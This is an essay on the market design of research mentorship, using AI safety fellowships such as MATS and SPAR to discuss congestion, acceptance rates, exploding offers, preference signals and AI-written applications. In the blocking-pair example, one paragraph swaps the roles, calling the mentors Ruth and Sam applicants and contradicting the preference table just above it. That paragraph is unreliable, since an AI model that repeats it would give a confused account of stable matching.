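# Matching early-career researchers with scarce mentors: market design problems and remedies

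## How research mentorship places are created and filled

A mentored research place is a temporary position in which a newcomer to a field works on a project supervised by an experienced researcher. Universities have long offered such places to doctoral students and, in summer, to undergraduates. More recently, independent fellowships have offered them in AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Most of these programmes attract far more applicants than they can take. They must also match applicants with mentors, and both sides have preferences. Economists call this a two-sided matching market, and market design is the branch of economics that studies and redesigns the rules of such markets.

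The AI safety fellowships are a convenient case because they publish much of their procedure and many of their numbers. The best documented is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), a non-profit that brings fellows to Berkeley or London for ten to twelve weeks of full-time research. MATS divides its places into streams, each consisting of one mentor, or a group of mentors who select fellows together, around a shared research agenda. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, a fellow in winter 2027 receives $1,600 a week ($19,200 over twelve weeks), plus travel, housing, office space and weekday meals, and can expect to meet the mentor for at least an hour a week.

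In many of the stream descriptions in MATS's *Autumn 2026*, mentors promise about an hour a week, plus replies to messages. Some mentors give more, and two or three hours a week is not unusual at the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group in Berkeley. One biosecurity mentor offers two half-hour meetings a week and warns applicants not to expect help debugging code.

SPAR is a part-time, remote programme in which each mentor proposes a project, commits two to ten hours a week, and may accept as many promising applicants as they like, or none. It advertised more than 130 projects for spring 2026. Pivotal runs a nine-week fellowship in London for about 25 people at a time, each with an outside mentor.

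Universities fill comparable places by older methods. In many American doctoral programmes in the life sciences, first-year students spend some weeks in each of several laboratories (a "rotation") and then join one whose head agrees to take them. The head often pays the student from research grants, so a laboratory with willing supervisors can still have no place to offer if it lacks the grant money. Research programmes for students tend to use a form and an interview. According to MPower's *Student Selection*, students in a University of Maryland programme rank their top three projects. Each mentor then receives files for all applicants to their project and interviews three to five of them.

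### Why no price balances supply and demand

In an ordinary market, a shortage raises the price until enough buyers drop out. Research mentorship has no price that could rise in this way, because the money mostly goes to the applicant. Besides MATS's stipend, cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), an online directory, lists £15,000 for thirteen weeks at LASR Labs in London and $8,400 a month at Astra, a five-month fellowship in Berkeley. Programmes announce these sums in advance and do not lower them when they receive many applications. A programme could cut its stipend to reduce applications, but this would deter people without savings and people with well-paid alternatives, and mentors have no particular reason to want to lose either group.

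Fellows seldom pay their mentors. In a retrospective on its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS reported that the benefits mentors most often named were helping new researchers, gaining mentoring experience and advancing AI safety. SPAR recruits mentors by offering help with their own research, grants of up to $30,000 for project expenses, and access to people they may later want to hire. The programme may also pay mentors a fee. BlueDot Impact's *Mentor* advertises $250 a session, for roughly five hours of work, for supervising learners on one of its short project courses.

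The fellow's work is a large part of what the mentor gets out of the arrangement, so it matters a great deal who the fellow is. The Alignment Research Center wants people with a strong background in mathematics. A MATS stream on physical defences against engineered pathogens calls for people who will ring up experts, contact companies and build prototypes, and a science degree is helpful but not required. The ideal fellow for one of these streams might be close to useless in the other. Applicants are choosy too, with good reason. Pivotal tells them that a strong match with a specific mentor can often matter more than their overall background. An auction would give each place to whoever could pay the most, and ability to pay is a poor guide to how well a fellow and a mentor match.

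At least one provider, Algoverse, does charge learners. Its main online AI research programme charges tuition, while its separate AI safety fellowship is free because philanthropic money funds it. One reader commenting on *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a 2026 guide for applicants, put the fee at about $3,000 and objected that the programme was selling research credentials. Algoverse's founder replied that tuition pays for mentorship, advising and computing, and that the programme opens research to students who lack the connections to get into a university laboratory. Both may be right. A fee can fund more mentoring, but it also weakens the credential, because employers can no longer tell how much a place reflects talent and how much it reflects ability to pay.

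### What is scarce

Mentors' hours, funded places, or applicants whom mentors want could be in short supply. The best evidence on this is MATS's choice of mentors for winter 2024–25, because MATS published an account of it with the numbers. Fellowships choose how many places to offer. MATS set that number and then decided which mentors would get the places, before any mentor picked a fellow.

Would-be mentors applied first, describing their field, their experience, the projects they might supervise and the number of fellows they expected to take. The 87 applicants expected to take about 223 fellows in total, but MATS planned for 80.

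MATS's staff do not claim expertise in every branch of the field, so they recruited advisers to judge the applications. They listed about 100 candidates and invited about 30, of whom 12 were available. The advisers came from research non-profits, the safety teams of AI companies, policy think tanks and grant-makers. Each rated mainly the applications close to their own expertise. They scored each application from 1 to 10, gave a minimum and an ideal number of fellows, stated their confidence and declared any conflict of interest. The median application had four reviewers, and all but one had at least three.

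MATS generally accepted everyone with an average of 7 or more. It also accepted some between 5 and 7, mainly to keep a spread of research areas and to offset any bias the advisers shared. In neglected areas, it gave extra attention to the advisers who specialised in them. MATS chose the two cut-offs partly to meet its target of 80, so it would presumably have set them lower with a larger budget.

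MATS also used the ratings to decide how many fellows each mentor got, combining them with the advisers' recommended numbers and, for returning mentors, with ratings from earlier fellows and from its own research managers. The resulting allocation was fairly concentrated, with the median fellow sharing a mentor with two others, up from one in summer 2024. MATS then added one very prominent researcher as a mentor, who had come forward late. Some mentors accepted fewer fellows than MATS had offered them, and MATS tried to pass the spare places to other mentors and to people on its waiting list. It finished with 77 fellows.

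The process changed the mix of research as well as its volume. MATS accepted 11 of the 18 prospective mentors in oversight and control (roughly, methods for supervising AI systems that may not be trustworthy) but only 7 of the 24 in interpretability, which studies the internal workings of AI models. The advisers therefore helped create a shortage for applicants set on interpretability, for reasons unrelated to those applicants.

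MATS describes the arrangement as a "chain of trust" in which advisers select mentors, mentors select fellows, and fellows often select their projects. A critic in the comments pointed out that outsiders could not check the first link from summary statistics about anonymous advisers. MATS had promised the advisers anonymity to get frank ratings. It later named ten of the twelve, and the other two declined to be named.

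On these figures, MATS ran out of funded places before it ran out of willing mentors. Prospective mentors offered to take 223 fellows, almost three times the 80 MATS planned to support. MATS did not break down the reasons for choosing 80, but places are expensive. At the rates it advertises for winter 2027, each fellow's stipend ($19,200) and computing ($24,000) cost $43,200, before housing, meals, travel and staff. At those rates, supporting the other 143 fellows would have added a little over $6 million to the cost of one cohort.

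The figure of 223 overstates the usable supply. It is the sum of what mentors said they expected to take, without having to commit, and it includes requests from mentors whom the advisers rated poorly. MATS left three of its 80 places unfilled despite having a waiting list, because it could not persuade enough of the mentors it wanted to take enough fellows. So mentoring hours were plentiful overall, but highly rated mentors had almost none left.

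In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders and concluded that a shortage of senior people able to supervise was a major bottleneck, even where an organisation had money to hire. Each senior researcher can take on only so many juniors before the quality of supervision drops. The interviews mainly concern permanent jobs, and managing someone all year is much more work than meeting a junior researcher weekly for three months. The report is also a synthesis of impressions, from an organisation whose purpose is to relieve this bottleneck. It is still good reason to doubt that money alone could multiply places several times over without a loss of quality.

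Programmes do not seem to be short of applicants whom mentors want, at least at their present sizes. According to an unsigned analysis of selection data from MATS (2026), the programme made about 120 offers for summer 2026 and put about 63 more applicants on its waiting list. Mentors had ranked those 63 as people they would take, so acceptable applicants outnumbered places by at least half. In the same analysis, mentors' average rating of their fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over the four preceding cohorts, while the programme grew. If the programme had been running out of good applicants, that average would probably have fallen. The evidence is not conclusive, because the mentors changed from cohort to cohort and may have changed what they look for.

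### Acceptance rates since 2022

MATS first took open applications in summer 2022, when it accepted 33% of applicants and every would-be mentor. In summer 2025 it accepted 4.3% of the people who entered the first stage, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. For winter 2026 it accepted 27% of would-be mentors.

Two sources give partial data on the cohorts in between. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, another part of the unsigned analysis, lists completed applications, and MATS's *Summer 2025* gives that cohort's numbers of fellows and mentors.

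| Cohort | Completed applications | Fellows | Fellows as share of applications | Would-be mentors | Mentors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | 77 | 8.8% | 87 | 38 |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 98 | 6.7% | 115 | 57 |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | about 120 | about 5.4% | no figure | about 100 |

The fall from 6.7% to 5.4% may reflect a change in who was counted. MATS reorganised its application for summer 2026, and the 2,210 appear to be everyone who finished the new first stage, while the earlier totals seem to cover people who finished the whole application. If so, 5.4% should be compared with the 4.3% of first-stage applicants in summer 2025, and a place became slightly easier to get. The long decline since 2022 is beyond doubt, but it is less clear whether it continued into 2026.

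MATS added mentors faster than fellows, so the ratio fell from about two fellows per mentor in winter 2024–25 to about 1.2 in summer 2026. Some of the drop may come from how mentors are counted, since several streams now have groups of mentors who supervise projects jointly. But the ratio would also fall if funding limited the number of places more than the supply of mentors did, because more mentors would then be sharing a slowly growing number of fellows.

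Acceptance rates at other programmes vary widely. The *Roadmap* puts the chance of getting into SPAR at about 20% for someone who applies to three to five projects. It also reports that the Anthropic Fellows Program, run by the AI company Anthropic, took 32 people from more than 2,000 applications in autumn 2025, which is at most 1.6%. Pivotal typically accepts around 3%. These rates make the field look more crowded than it is, because the same people apply to several programmes. Someone who applies to five programmes submits five applications but needs only one place. Strong applicants may also receive more than one offer, so every programme must guess which of its offers they will accept.

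### What a matching procedure can change

A better procedure for matching applicants with mentors would change who gets a place and with whom, but it would add hardly any places. If MATS has funds for 120 fellows, it will have 120 fellows under any sensible set of rules, and some two thousand applicants will be turned away. At most, good rules can fill the occasional place that would otherwise stay empty, as three did in winter 2024–25. Creating more places requires more funding and more supervisors. MATS created more in 2026 by adding an autumn cohort, which brought it to three fellowships a year.

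Matching mentors and applicants well still matters because both are so particular. To see what can go wrong, suppose two mentors, Ruth and Sam, have one place each, and three people apply to both.

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth (mentor) | Lena | Omar | Priya |
| Sam (mentor) | Lena | Omar | would rather take nobody |
| Lena | Ruth | Sam | |
| Omar | Ruth | Sam | |
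| Priya | Sam | Ruth | |

Suppose two applicants, Ruth and Sam, are matched with two mentors, Omar and Lena respectively. Ruth would rather have Lena than Omar, and Lena would rather have Ruth than Sam. Ruth and Lena are a **blocking pair**, an applicant and a mentor who prefer each other to their assigned partners. If the rules allow it, they have good reason to leave those partners and work together.

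If Ruth is instead matched with Lena and Sam with Omar, no blocking pair remains. Omar would still prefer Ruth, but she has the fellow she wanted most. Sam would still prefer Lena, but Lena prefers Ruth. Priya would like either mentor, but both prefer the fellows they have. Economists call this a **stable matching**, an assignment with no blocking pair and nobody placed against their will. The second condition rules out, for instance, a programme assigning Priya to Sam to complete its cohort when Sam would rather supervise no one.

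Stability is a limited standard. Omar and Sam both miss their first choice in the stable matching, and Priya has no place under either assignment because there are three applicants for two places. A stable matching also doesn't guarantee the best research. It is based on people's own preferences, so a mentor who ranks applicants badly will get a stable match with the wrong person. It does ensure that no mentor and applicant would both rather have each other than their assigned partners. Ruth and Lena are such a pair in the unstable assignment. If they are in one programme that controls the stipends, they may be unable to switch, and the result is a worse pairing. If Ruth and Sam belong to different programmes, Lena can leave Sam's for Ruth's, and Sam loses a fellow at short notice.

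The bad assignment could easily happen even if everyone acts sensibly. If Sam chooses in September and Ruth in November, Lena hears from Sam first and accepts, because she cannot know whether Ruth will want her. If both mentors and all three applicants had been available at the same time, she could have compared the two offers. A **thick market** has many participants on both sides available at the same time, and much of market design consists of getting people into such a market and keeping them there.

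Three problems commonly interfere with matching. Congestion arises when people don't have enough time or attention to consider all the applications, or make all the offers, that they would want to. Ruth, for example, has two hundred files and one free evening, and never reaches Lena's. An exploding offer expires before the applicant can learn what other offers will come, as when Sam gives Lena until Friday. Unraveling occurs when offers are made earlier and earlier, before useful information about applicants exists. It would begin if Ruth lost Lena to a September offer and decided to make her own in August.

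## Congestion in reading applications and making offers

Congestion has two main causes. Each applicant gains by applying widely, even though this creates no new places, so mentors receive more applications than they can read. When mentors make offers, they often have to wait for one person's answer before they can ask the next, so the season may end before they fill their places.

### Why applicants apply so widely

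Suppose ten mentors have one place each and 100 equally good applicants want them. If every applicant applies to one mentor, each mentor gets ten applications and each applicant has a 10% chance. An applicant who applies to five mentors while everyone else applies to one has a chance of about 38%, so the others have reason to do the same. Once everyone applies to five, each applicant's chance is back to 10%, but each mentor has 50 applications to read. At ten minutes an application, the reading takes each mentor more than eight hours instead of under two. No applicant can safely cut back alone, because someone who applied to only one mentor would have a chance of about 2%.

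Real applicants face a similar incentive to apply to many projects. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, people who applied to more projects in autumn 2025 were more likely to get into one.

| Applications sent | Accepted into any project | Rough chance per application |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 13% | 9% |
| 3–5 | 20% | 5% |
| 6–10 | 33% | 5% |

The last column estimates the chance, p, that a single application succeeds. It uses the midpoint of each band as the number of applications, n, and assumes that each application succeeds independently with the same chance. The estimate is the value of p for which the chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − p)^n, equals the acceptance rate that SPAR reports. The 9% depends heavily on the midpoint. If almost everyone in the lowest band sent two applications, it would be nearer 7%.

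These figures don't prove that sending more applications causes success, because applicants choose how many to send. Someone with experience in several fields will find more suitable projects and will probably do better on each one. People who send only one or two applications may be less committed, or they may have picked the projects that fit them best, and such selectivity would help explain their higher rate per application. Even if the whole difference were causal, 33% would be the chance for someone who applies more widely than most, and SPAR could not accept a third of its applicants just because they all sent eight applications.

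MATS's *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?*, part of its unsigned analysis of selection data, reports similar data along with a measure of applicants' quality. In summer 2026, 5.5% of people who applied to one or two streams made a stream's ranked list, compared with about 18% of those who applied to between three and ten and between 23% and 30% of those who applied to more. Those who applied widely also had higher composite scores, MATS's overall rating of research, technical and soft skills. The analysis therefore attributes most of the gain to quality and calls the effect of extra applications small.

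The analyst's own regression doesn't support this. With both factors included, the standardised coefficient was 0.28 for the number of streams and 0.19 for the composite score, so breadth predicted success at least as well as measured quality. The composite is a rough measure, so some of the 0.28 may reflect quality it misses. But an applicant who read these numbers would have little reason to apply to fewer streams.

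### The reading load

SPAR's most popular project in autumn 2025 received 249 applications and its least popular received five. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take the first mentor about 41 hours and the second 50 minutes. SPAR asks mentors for at most ten hours a week, so 41 hours is about four weeks' work before any fellow has started. Few mentors would spend that long reading applications. A mentor with one free weekend might give each application three or four minutes, or stop reading after finding enough good applicants.

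SPAR tries to spread applicants out by marking projects with fewer applications. For spring 2026, it also warned that mentors would review applications as they arrived and that popular projects would fill quickly. A strong application sent on the last day might therefore arrive after the project has filled.

The counts below, from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, show how this larger programme narrowed its applicant pool for summer 2026.

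| Stage | People | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached stream review | 804 | 36% |
| Invited to an interview or trial task | 519 | 24% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The total is seven lower than the 2,210 completed applications in the previous section because it excludes duplicates. MATS made the largest cut before any mentor had read an application, using automated scoring to reduce 1,991 people to 804.

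A companion page, MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, gives 1,059 applicants at the stream stage instead of 804 because it counts everyone who submitted at least one stream application. The smaller figure is based on the furthest stage that MATS recorded for each person. The difference may come from people MATS cut after they had chosen their streams but before the streams began reading applications. The share of stream-stage applicants who made it onto a ranked list is 24% using the smaller count and 18% using the larger.

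Those 1,059 people sent 9,143 applications to 46 streams, according to MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?*. Each stream received about 200 on average. At ten minutes per application, that is 33 hours of reading per stream and about 1,500 hours across the programme. The true load was probably somewhat lower if mentors never saw some of these applications, although the total leaves out one stream that ran its own selection. Streams ranked the applicant in only 257 cases, or just under 3%.

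About 29% of applicants applied to more than ten streams each, and together they sent roughly 60% of the applications. They were also among the strongest applicants, so mentors could not save time by ignoring them.

### What applicants spend

One applicant who kept a record spent 22 hours applying to MATS: four on the general application, 13 on applications to individual streams, two on a coding test and three on a trial task. MATS rejected the application. The same person applied to seven programmes in all, spent about 60 hours on them and took up a full-time place at Astra. Another applicant, accepted to a MATS stream for autumn 2026, estimated spending 35 to 40 hours on MATS alone. More than half of that time went on written answers for nine streams, eight of which rejected the application.

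MATS has told applicants that a strong written answer takes 45 to 90 minutes. If each of the 9,143 stream applications in summer 2026 took an hour, applicants spent about 73 hours writing for every offer MATS made, compared with roughly 12 hours of reading by mentors. These numbers are rough, since some streams ask several questions and some ask none. But applicants probably bear most of the burden of congestion, and most of them get no place.

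Overlapping deadlines add to the strain on applicants. A former fellow who had applied to seven programmes complained that several set their second-round deadlines for the same weekend. The fellow argued that a week is enough for one second round but not several, so good applicants hand in poor work and drop the less prestigious programmes. People with full-time jobs suffer most. The fellow suggested leaving two weekends between an invitation and its deadline.

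This complaint points to a difficulty with thick markets, because programmes that decide at the same time also tend to set their essays and tests at the same time. Programmes could stagger these and still announce their decisions together.

Programs can also shorten their applications. MATS did this with its first-stage application for summer 2026, and most people finished it in one to two hours. Completed applications rose from 1,296 in the previous cohort to 2,210, though a change in who was counted and growing interest in the field may explain part of the rise. Still, an easier application saves each applicant time but also attracts more applicants.

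### A model of excess applications

Arnosti, Johari and Kanoria (2021), in *Managing Congestion in Matching Markets*, modeled how far this process would go if everyone acted in their own interest. Each employer has one opening, and there are r applicants per employer. Each application costs the applicant a small fraction, c, of the value of a job. Employers must pay to screen applicants to find out whether they are suitable, and don't know whether an applicant has already taken another job. Applicants accept the first offer they get.

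An applicant who sends m applications, each with a chance p of producing an offer, can expect a payoff of

1 − e^(−mp) − cm.

The first two terms give the chance of at least one offer, and the last is the cost of applying. The best number of applications is m = (1/p) × ln(p/c), when p is greater than c. If each application has a 5% chance of an offer and costs 2% of the value of a place, the applicant should send about 18. But p falls as everyone sends more applications. Applicants ignore the harm they do to one another, and Arnosti and colleagues call the result a "tragedy of the commons".

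Employers, too, keep screening only while enough of the people they screen are still available. If screening takes a lot of effort and most good applicants have already gone, some employers give up, and those who continue gain nothing on balance. Arnosti and colleagues call such a market screening-limited. This mostly happens when employers outnumber applicants and applying takes little effort. Where applicants far outnumber places, as in the fellowships, the market is almost always application-limited, so employers do well while applicants waste effort competing with one another.

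In the model, when there are more applicants than places (r > 1) and the market is application-limited, applicants as a group keep at most a fraction 1 − (r − 1) × ln(r/(r − 1)) of the total value of the places. This limit is about a half at 1.4 applicants per place and a third at 1.9. At MATS's summer 2026 ratio of about 17.5 applicants per offer, it is about 3%, so applying would use up nearly all the benefit of the fellowship.

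Actual waste seems well short of that. If each stream application took an hour and each first-stage form an hour and a half, MATS applicants spent about 100 hours per offer, not including tests and interviews. At $50 an hour that is $5,000, about a quarter of the current twelve-week stipend, and a place is surely worth more than its stipend. One likely reason for the gap is that applicants in the model are identical, so nobody has grounds to give up early. Real applicants know something about their chances, and MATS rejects many of them before they have spent long applying.

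In the model, applicants benefit most from a limit on how many applications each person may send. When places are scarce and applying is easy, the right limit brings applicants close to the highest total benefit possible, because the same number of people get places and everyone puts less into applying. Making each application more burdensome, with a fee or a longer form, helps employers as much as a limit does but never helps applicants. Kanoria and Saban (2017), in *Facilitating the search for partners on matching platforms*, found in a second model that restricting what participants can see or do can also reduce wasteful competition, even when screening is easy.

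Employers would not always welcome a limit on applications. Arnosti and colleagues proved that some limit makes both sides better off in a screening-limited market. With 17.5 applicants per place, however, an employer in the model can nearly always find someone suitable and available, so any limit that applicants would notice saves the employer little time and slightly lowers its chance of filling the place.

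An employer in the model stops at the first suitable person who accepts, while a research mentor usually wants the best applicant and has to read many of the applications to find them. A limit on applications would therefore save mentors more time than it saves employers in the model. It could also harm mentors more, if the best person for a project had used up their applications elsewhere.

### AI-written applications

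All this assumes that mentors learn something from reading an application. A tailored letter used to show that the writer had put in time and understood the job. AI writing tools can produce one in seconds, which could make each application less informative and increase the number of applications. There is better evidence for the first effect than for the second.

Much of the evidence on AI-written cover letters comes from Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short jobs. In April 2023, it gave some of its paying members a button that wrote a tailored cover letter. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) used more than five million letters to compare workers with and without the tool. They measured tailoring by how closely the key words in a letter matched those in the job post. Access to the tool made letters more tailored, especially for workers who had tailored them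 little before. Most users submitted the generated text with hardly any changes.

After the tool launched, the correlation between a well-tailored letter and a callback fell by 52%. The drop was larger among experienced employers. It also affected letters written without the tool, since employers could not tell which letters had been written with it. Employers relied more on the platform's reputation score, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or in how many jobs workers completed, but they consider this result preliminary.

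Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied the same platform with a different measure of tailoring. Before the new tools, employers paid considerable attention to customised applications. Afterwards they did not, and customisation no longer predicted whether a worker would complete the job. Galdin and Silbert argue that the effect depends on how crowded the market is. Where workers can find jobs easily, they can use AI to explain what work they want, which may improve matching. Fellowships with 17 applicants per place look more like the crowded case.

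Fellowship applicants also use these tools. MATS ran applicants' written answers for summer 2026 through Pangram, a program that estimates whether text is AI-generated. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that Pangram flagged at least one answer from 37% of the people whose writing it checked. On the most widely checked question, streams later ranked 5.1% of the applicants whose answers Pangram flagged and 9.7% of those whose answers it judged to be human-written. The data can't show whether reviewers marked down text that sounded generated or the flagged answers were simply worse.

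The detector is probably not the main weakness. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested Pangram on 495 human-written passages from blogs, fiction and scientific writing, and Pangram flagged none of them. But essays that applicants draft themselves and then have a chatbot polish for English are harder to classify, and more common in a programme that recruits worldwide.

It is less clear that AI has increased the number of applications. Cui and colleagues cite a press report that applications on LinkedIn rose 45% in a year, and many people believe AI is a main cause, but a weak job market could have the same effect. Freelancer.com is a poor place to look for an increase because it caps each member's monthly bids. The growth at MATS came in the same round as the shorter form, which could also explain it.

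If essays become less informative, mentors will probably rely more on track records, as employers on Freelancer.com did. For a fellowship, a track record means publications, earlier programmes and references from people the mentor knows. Relying on these would save reading time but put newcomers at a disadvantage, and the fellowships exist largely to bring newcomers in.

### Offers made one at a time

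Even if every mentor has read every application and knows whom to choose, the market can fail to reach a stable matching because offers take time. The clearest study of this, Roth and Xing's *Turnaround Time and Bottlenecks in Market Clearing* (1997), examined how American clinical psychologists found internships. Each year, about 500 sites offered just over 2,000 positions. They made all their offers by telephone on one day in February, between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m. Central time.

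The rules seemed to favor applicants. No site could make an offer before nine, and every offer stayed open until four. An applicant could accept an offer, reject it or hold it while waiting for a better one, but could hold only one at a time. Sites could not ask applicants in advance how highly they ranked the site.

Roth and Xing spent the 1993 selection day with one programme that had five positions and a ranked list of 20 candidates. About half a dozen candidates had already volunteered that it was their first choice. The directors described their strategy as "don't tie up offers with people who will hold them all day". They made their first offers to candidates 1, 2, 3, 5 and 12, because 3, 5 and 12 had promised to accept at once. Those three did so, but candidate 1 held the offer for eight minutes and then declined. Meanwhile, candidate 8 had rung to say the programme was now her first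 choice, so the directors skipped number 4 and called her. Candidate 2 had gone elsewhere, and number 10 took the last position at 9:21.

The programme filled its places in 21 minutes with its third, fifth, eighth, tenth and twelfth choices, without ever making candidate 4 an offer. If candidate 4 preferred this programme to wherever they ended up, the two were a blocking pair.

To find out why directors behaved like this, Roth and Xing simulated a market with 200 students and 50 employers, each with four places. Each student ranked 20 employers at random, and employers ranked their applicants at random. Making an offer took five minutes, and rejecting an offer already on hold took one minute. Everyone followed their true preferences. Roth and Xing first ran the simulation 100 times without a closing time.

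On average the market took 18 hours and 18 minutes to settle. It started quickly because all the employers could call at once. They made about 400 of the 882 offers in the first hour, and 90% of students had an offer after about an hour. By then most employers had all four places on offer and had to wait for a rejection before calling anyone else. Each rejection freed one place and led to one call, which might cause another rejection elsewhere. In the later hours employers made about ten offers an hour, and often only one call was in progress in the whole market, so more telephones would have helped only at the start.

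Roth and Xing proved that, given enough time, this procedure always ends in a stable matching, the same one that a central computer would produce from the same preferences. But the market closed after seven hours, when about one student in six had still not heard from the employer they would eventually have joined, and slow replies made this problem much worse.

| Simulated market | Students with their first choice (of 200) | Students in a blocking pair (of 200) |
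|---|---|---|
| No closing time | 51 | 0 |
| Seven hours, prompt replies | 41 | 17 |
| Seven hours, up to 20 students sit on a second offer for two hours | 36 | 30 |
| Seven hours, students torn between two similar offers hold both until the close | 24 | 78 |

In the last of these markets, only about 24 students held two offers. This was enough to stop all new offers after the fourth hour, because each held a place that someone else was waiting for, and that person was in turn holding another. Because an eighth of the students were undecided, nearly 40% of all students ended up in a blocking pair.

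Agreement among employers also slows the market. In further simulations, students ranked all 50 employers. After seven hours, 99% of students had an offer when employers had unrelated preferences, but only 31% did when all employers ranked the students identically, because employers were all trying to reach the same few students first. Fellowships that judge applicants by similar tests and references are likely to face some of this delay.

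Keeping the market open longer does not necessarily relieve congestion. The psychologists' market once lasted five days, but nobody can sit by a telephone that long, so each reply takes longer. Congestion depends on how many offers an employer has time to make in succession for one place. A seven-hour market with a six-minute turnaround allows at most 70. A market open 100 times as long would allow fewer if each turnaround took more than ten hours.

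Some employers don't want more time. Once candidates an employer likes are holding offers for all its places, each extra hour increases the risk that one of them will turn it down. An employer that receives a rejection just before closing time may be left with an empty place. Both kinds of employer have reason to look for candidates who will accept immediately and, in markets without the psychologists' rules, to set short deadlines. A short deadline helps the employer that sets it, but it takes applicants off the market before other employers can reach them.

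The psychologists replaced the telephone day with a central match in the 1998–99 season. Both sides submit ranked lists, and a computer works through the offers and rejections. The chain of calls that took 18 hours in the simulations takes a computer almost no time.

Fellowships work far more slowly than the psychologists did. A programme that gives people a week to reply and must settle its cohort within five weeks can make at most five offers in succession for a place. MATS shortens the process internally by collecting ranked lists from its streams before it makes offers, but it still has to wait for people considering other programmes. It made 126 offers for summer 2026, and 108 people had accepted by the analysis in May, a month before the programme began. Each of the other 18 offers presumably tied up a place while someone decided. By the time such a place comes free, the best people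 on the waiting list may have committed elsewhere.

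## Signals, application limits and shared screening

A mentor with 200 applications would save time by starting with the people who most want to work on that project. Asking applicants how keen they are doesn't help, because someone who applies to nine streams has every reason to tell all nine that they are the first choice. If each applicant has only one token to send, sending it to one mentor means not sending it to another. Applicants will therefore send it where it matters most to them, and the mentor who receives it can believe it. Economists call such a token a preference signal. AI writing tools produced more of the tailored letters that Galdin and Silbert studied, but they can't produce more tokens.

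### Why rationing makes a signal useful

*Preference Signaling in Matching Markets* (Coles, Kushnir and Niederle, 2010) models a market so congested that each employer can make only one offer. Employers know their own preferences but not the applicants'. If the employers are mentors, the smallest version has two, Ruth and Sam, with one place each, and two applicants, Lena and Omar. Everyone is equally likely to prefer either person on the other side. A match with a first choice is worth 1, a match with a second choice is worth x (between 0 and 1), and no match is worth 0.

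Without signals, Ruth and Sam each make an offer to their favourite. Half the time they have the same favourite, who can accept only one of them, so there is one match instead of two, and the average is 1.5 matches.

Now suppose Lena and Omar each send one signal to the mentor they prefer. Half the time they prefer different mentors, and if each mentor makes an offer to the person who signalled, everyone is matched. The other half of the time, both signal to the same mentor, and the other mentor has to guess as before. The average number of matches rises to ½ × 2 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75.

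| | No signals | Mentors follow signals |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of matches | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Applicant's expected payoff | 0.5 + x/4 | 0.75 + x/8 |
| Mentor's expected payoff | 0.75 | 0.625 + x/4 |

(The working paper prints the applicant's payoff with signals as 0.75, which seems to leave out the times when an applicant gets their second choice.)

Applicants always gain from signals. Mentors gain only if x is above 0.5, that is, if a second choice is worth more than half as much as a first. Signals reduce a mentor's chance of ending up with nobody from 25% to 12.5%, but they also reduce the chance of getting their favourite from 75% to 62.5%. Each mentor who follows signals makes it riskier for the others to ignore them. Suppose Ruth prefers Lena, but only Omar has signalled to her. Omar is sure to accept, while Lena must have signalled to Sam. If Sam follows signals, Ruth has no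 chance of getting Lena, so she does better to follow signals too and choose Omar.

Coles and colleagues proved that the same pattern holds in larger markets with random preferences. Signals raise the expected number of matches and make workers better off, while employers may gain or lose. The number of matches rises most when the two sides are about the same size. In fellowships the two sides are far from equal, and nearly all places are already filled. Signals could still help by improving who is matched with whom and by helping mentors choose which applications to read first. The model doesn't cover the second benefit, because its employers already know whom they prefer.

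Signals can also do harm. Kushnir's *Harmful Signaling in Matching Markets* considers a market where nearly all workers have the same, well-known preferences. Employers can already predict fairly well which offers workers will accept. A signal from a worker with unusual preferences gives one employer information that the others lack, so employers can end up making offers to the same worker when they otherwise would not have. This might happen in a field where everyone wants the same three famous mentors, but fellowship applicants' interests probably vary too much for it to be usual.

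### Two signals for economists

The American Economic Association (AEA) has run a signalling service for new PhD economists since 2006. Each candidate may choose up to two employers, and the association privately tells those employers that the candidate is especially interested in an interview. When Coles and colleagues described the scheme, a department typically interviewed about 20 of its hundreds of applicants over a single weekend. Most departments had more good candidates than interview slots, so it was useful to know which candidates might come.

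Data from the scheme link signals to a higher chance of an interview, but Coles and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. Candidates choose where to signal, and they may pick departments that would have interviewed them anyway. Coles and colleagues also describe a field experiment on a Korean dating site, which gives better evidence of cause and effect. Users could attach one of a few "virtual roses" to a request for a date, and people of both sexes were more likely to accept a request with a rose. The effect was strongest among people of average attractiveness, who might otherwise have suspected they were a fallback. An ordinary mentor who receives an application from an outstanding candidate may suspect the same.

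The service requires little effort from candidates or employers. According to the AEA's *Signaling for Interviews in the Economics Job Market* (2026), employers don't register, because the signals go to the email address on their job advertisement. This year's candidates had three weeks to choose where to send their signals, and the association scheduled delivery for 3 December.

### Few signals or many in medical residency

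American medicine has tried signals on a much larger scale. New doctors apply for residencies, the hospital posts where they train in a specialty, through a central service run by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC). Applicants attach signals to some of their applications, and programmes use them when deciding whom to interview. Each specialty chooses how many signals an applicant gets, so researchers can compare specialties.

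Each interview rate in the table is the median programme's rate for graduates of American MD schools in the 2025–26 season (AAMC, 2026). The numbers of signals are from the previous season (AAMC, *Exploring the Relationship Between Program Signaling & Interview Invitations Across Specialties*, 2025).

| Specialty | Signals per applicant | Interviewed, with signal | Interviewed, without signal |
|---|---|---|---|
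| Child neurology | 3 | 79% | 56% |
| Family medicine | 5 | 78% | 49% |
| Paediatrics | 5 | 86% | 59% |
| Otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat) | 25 | 37% | 1% |
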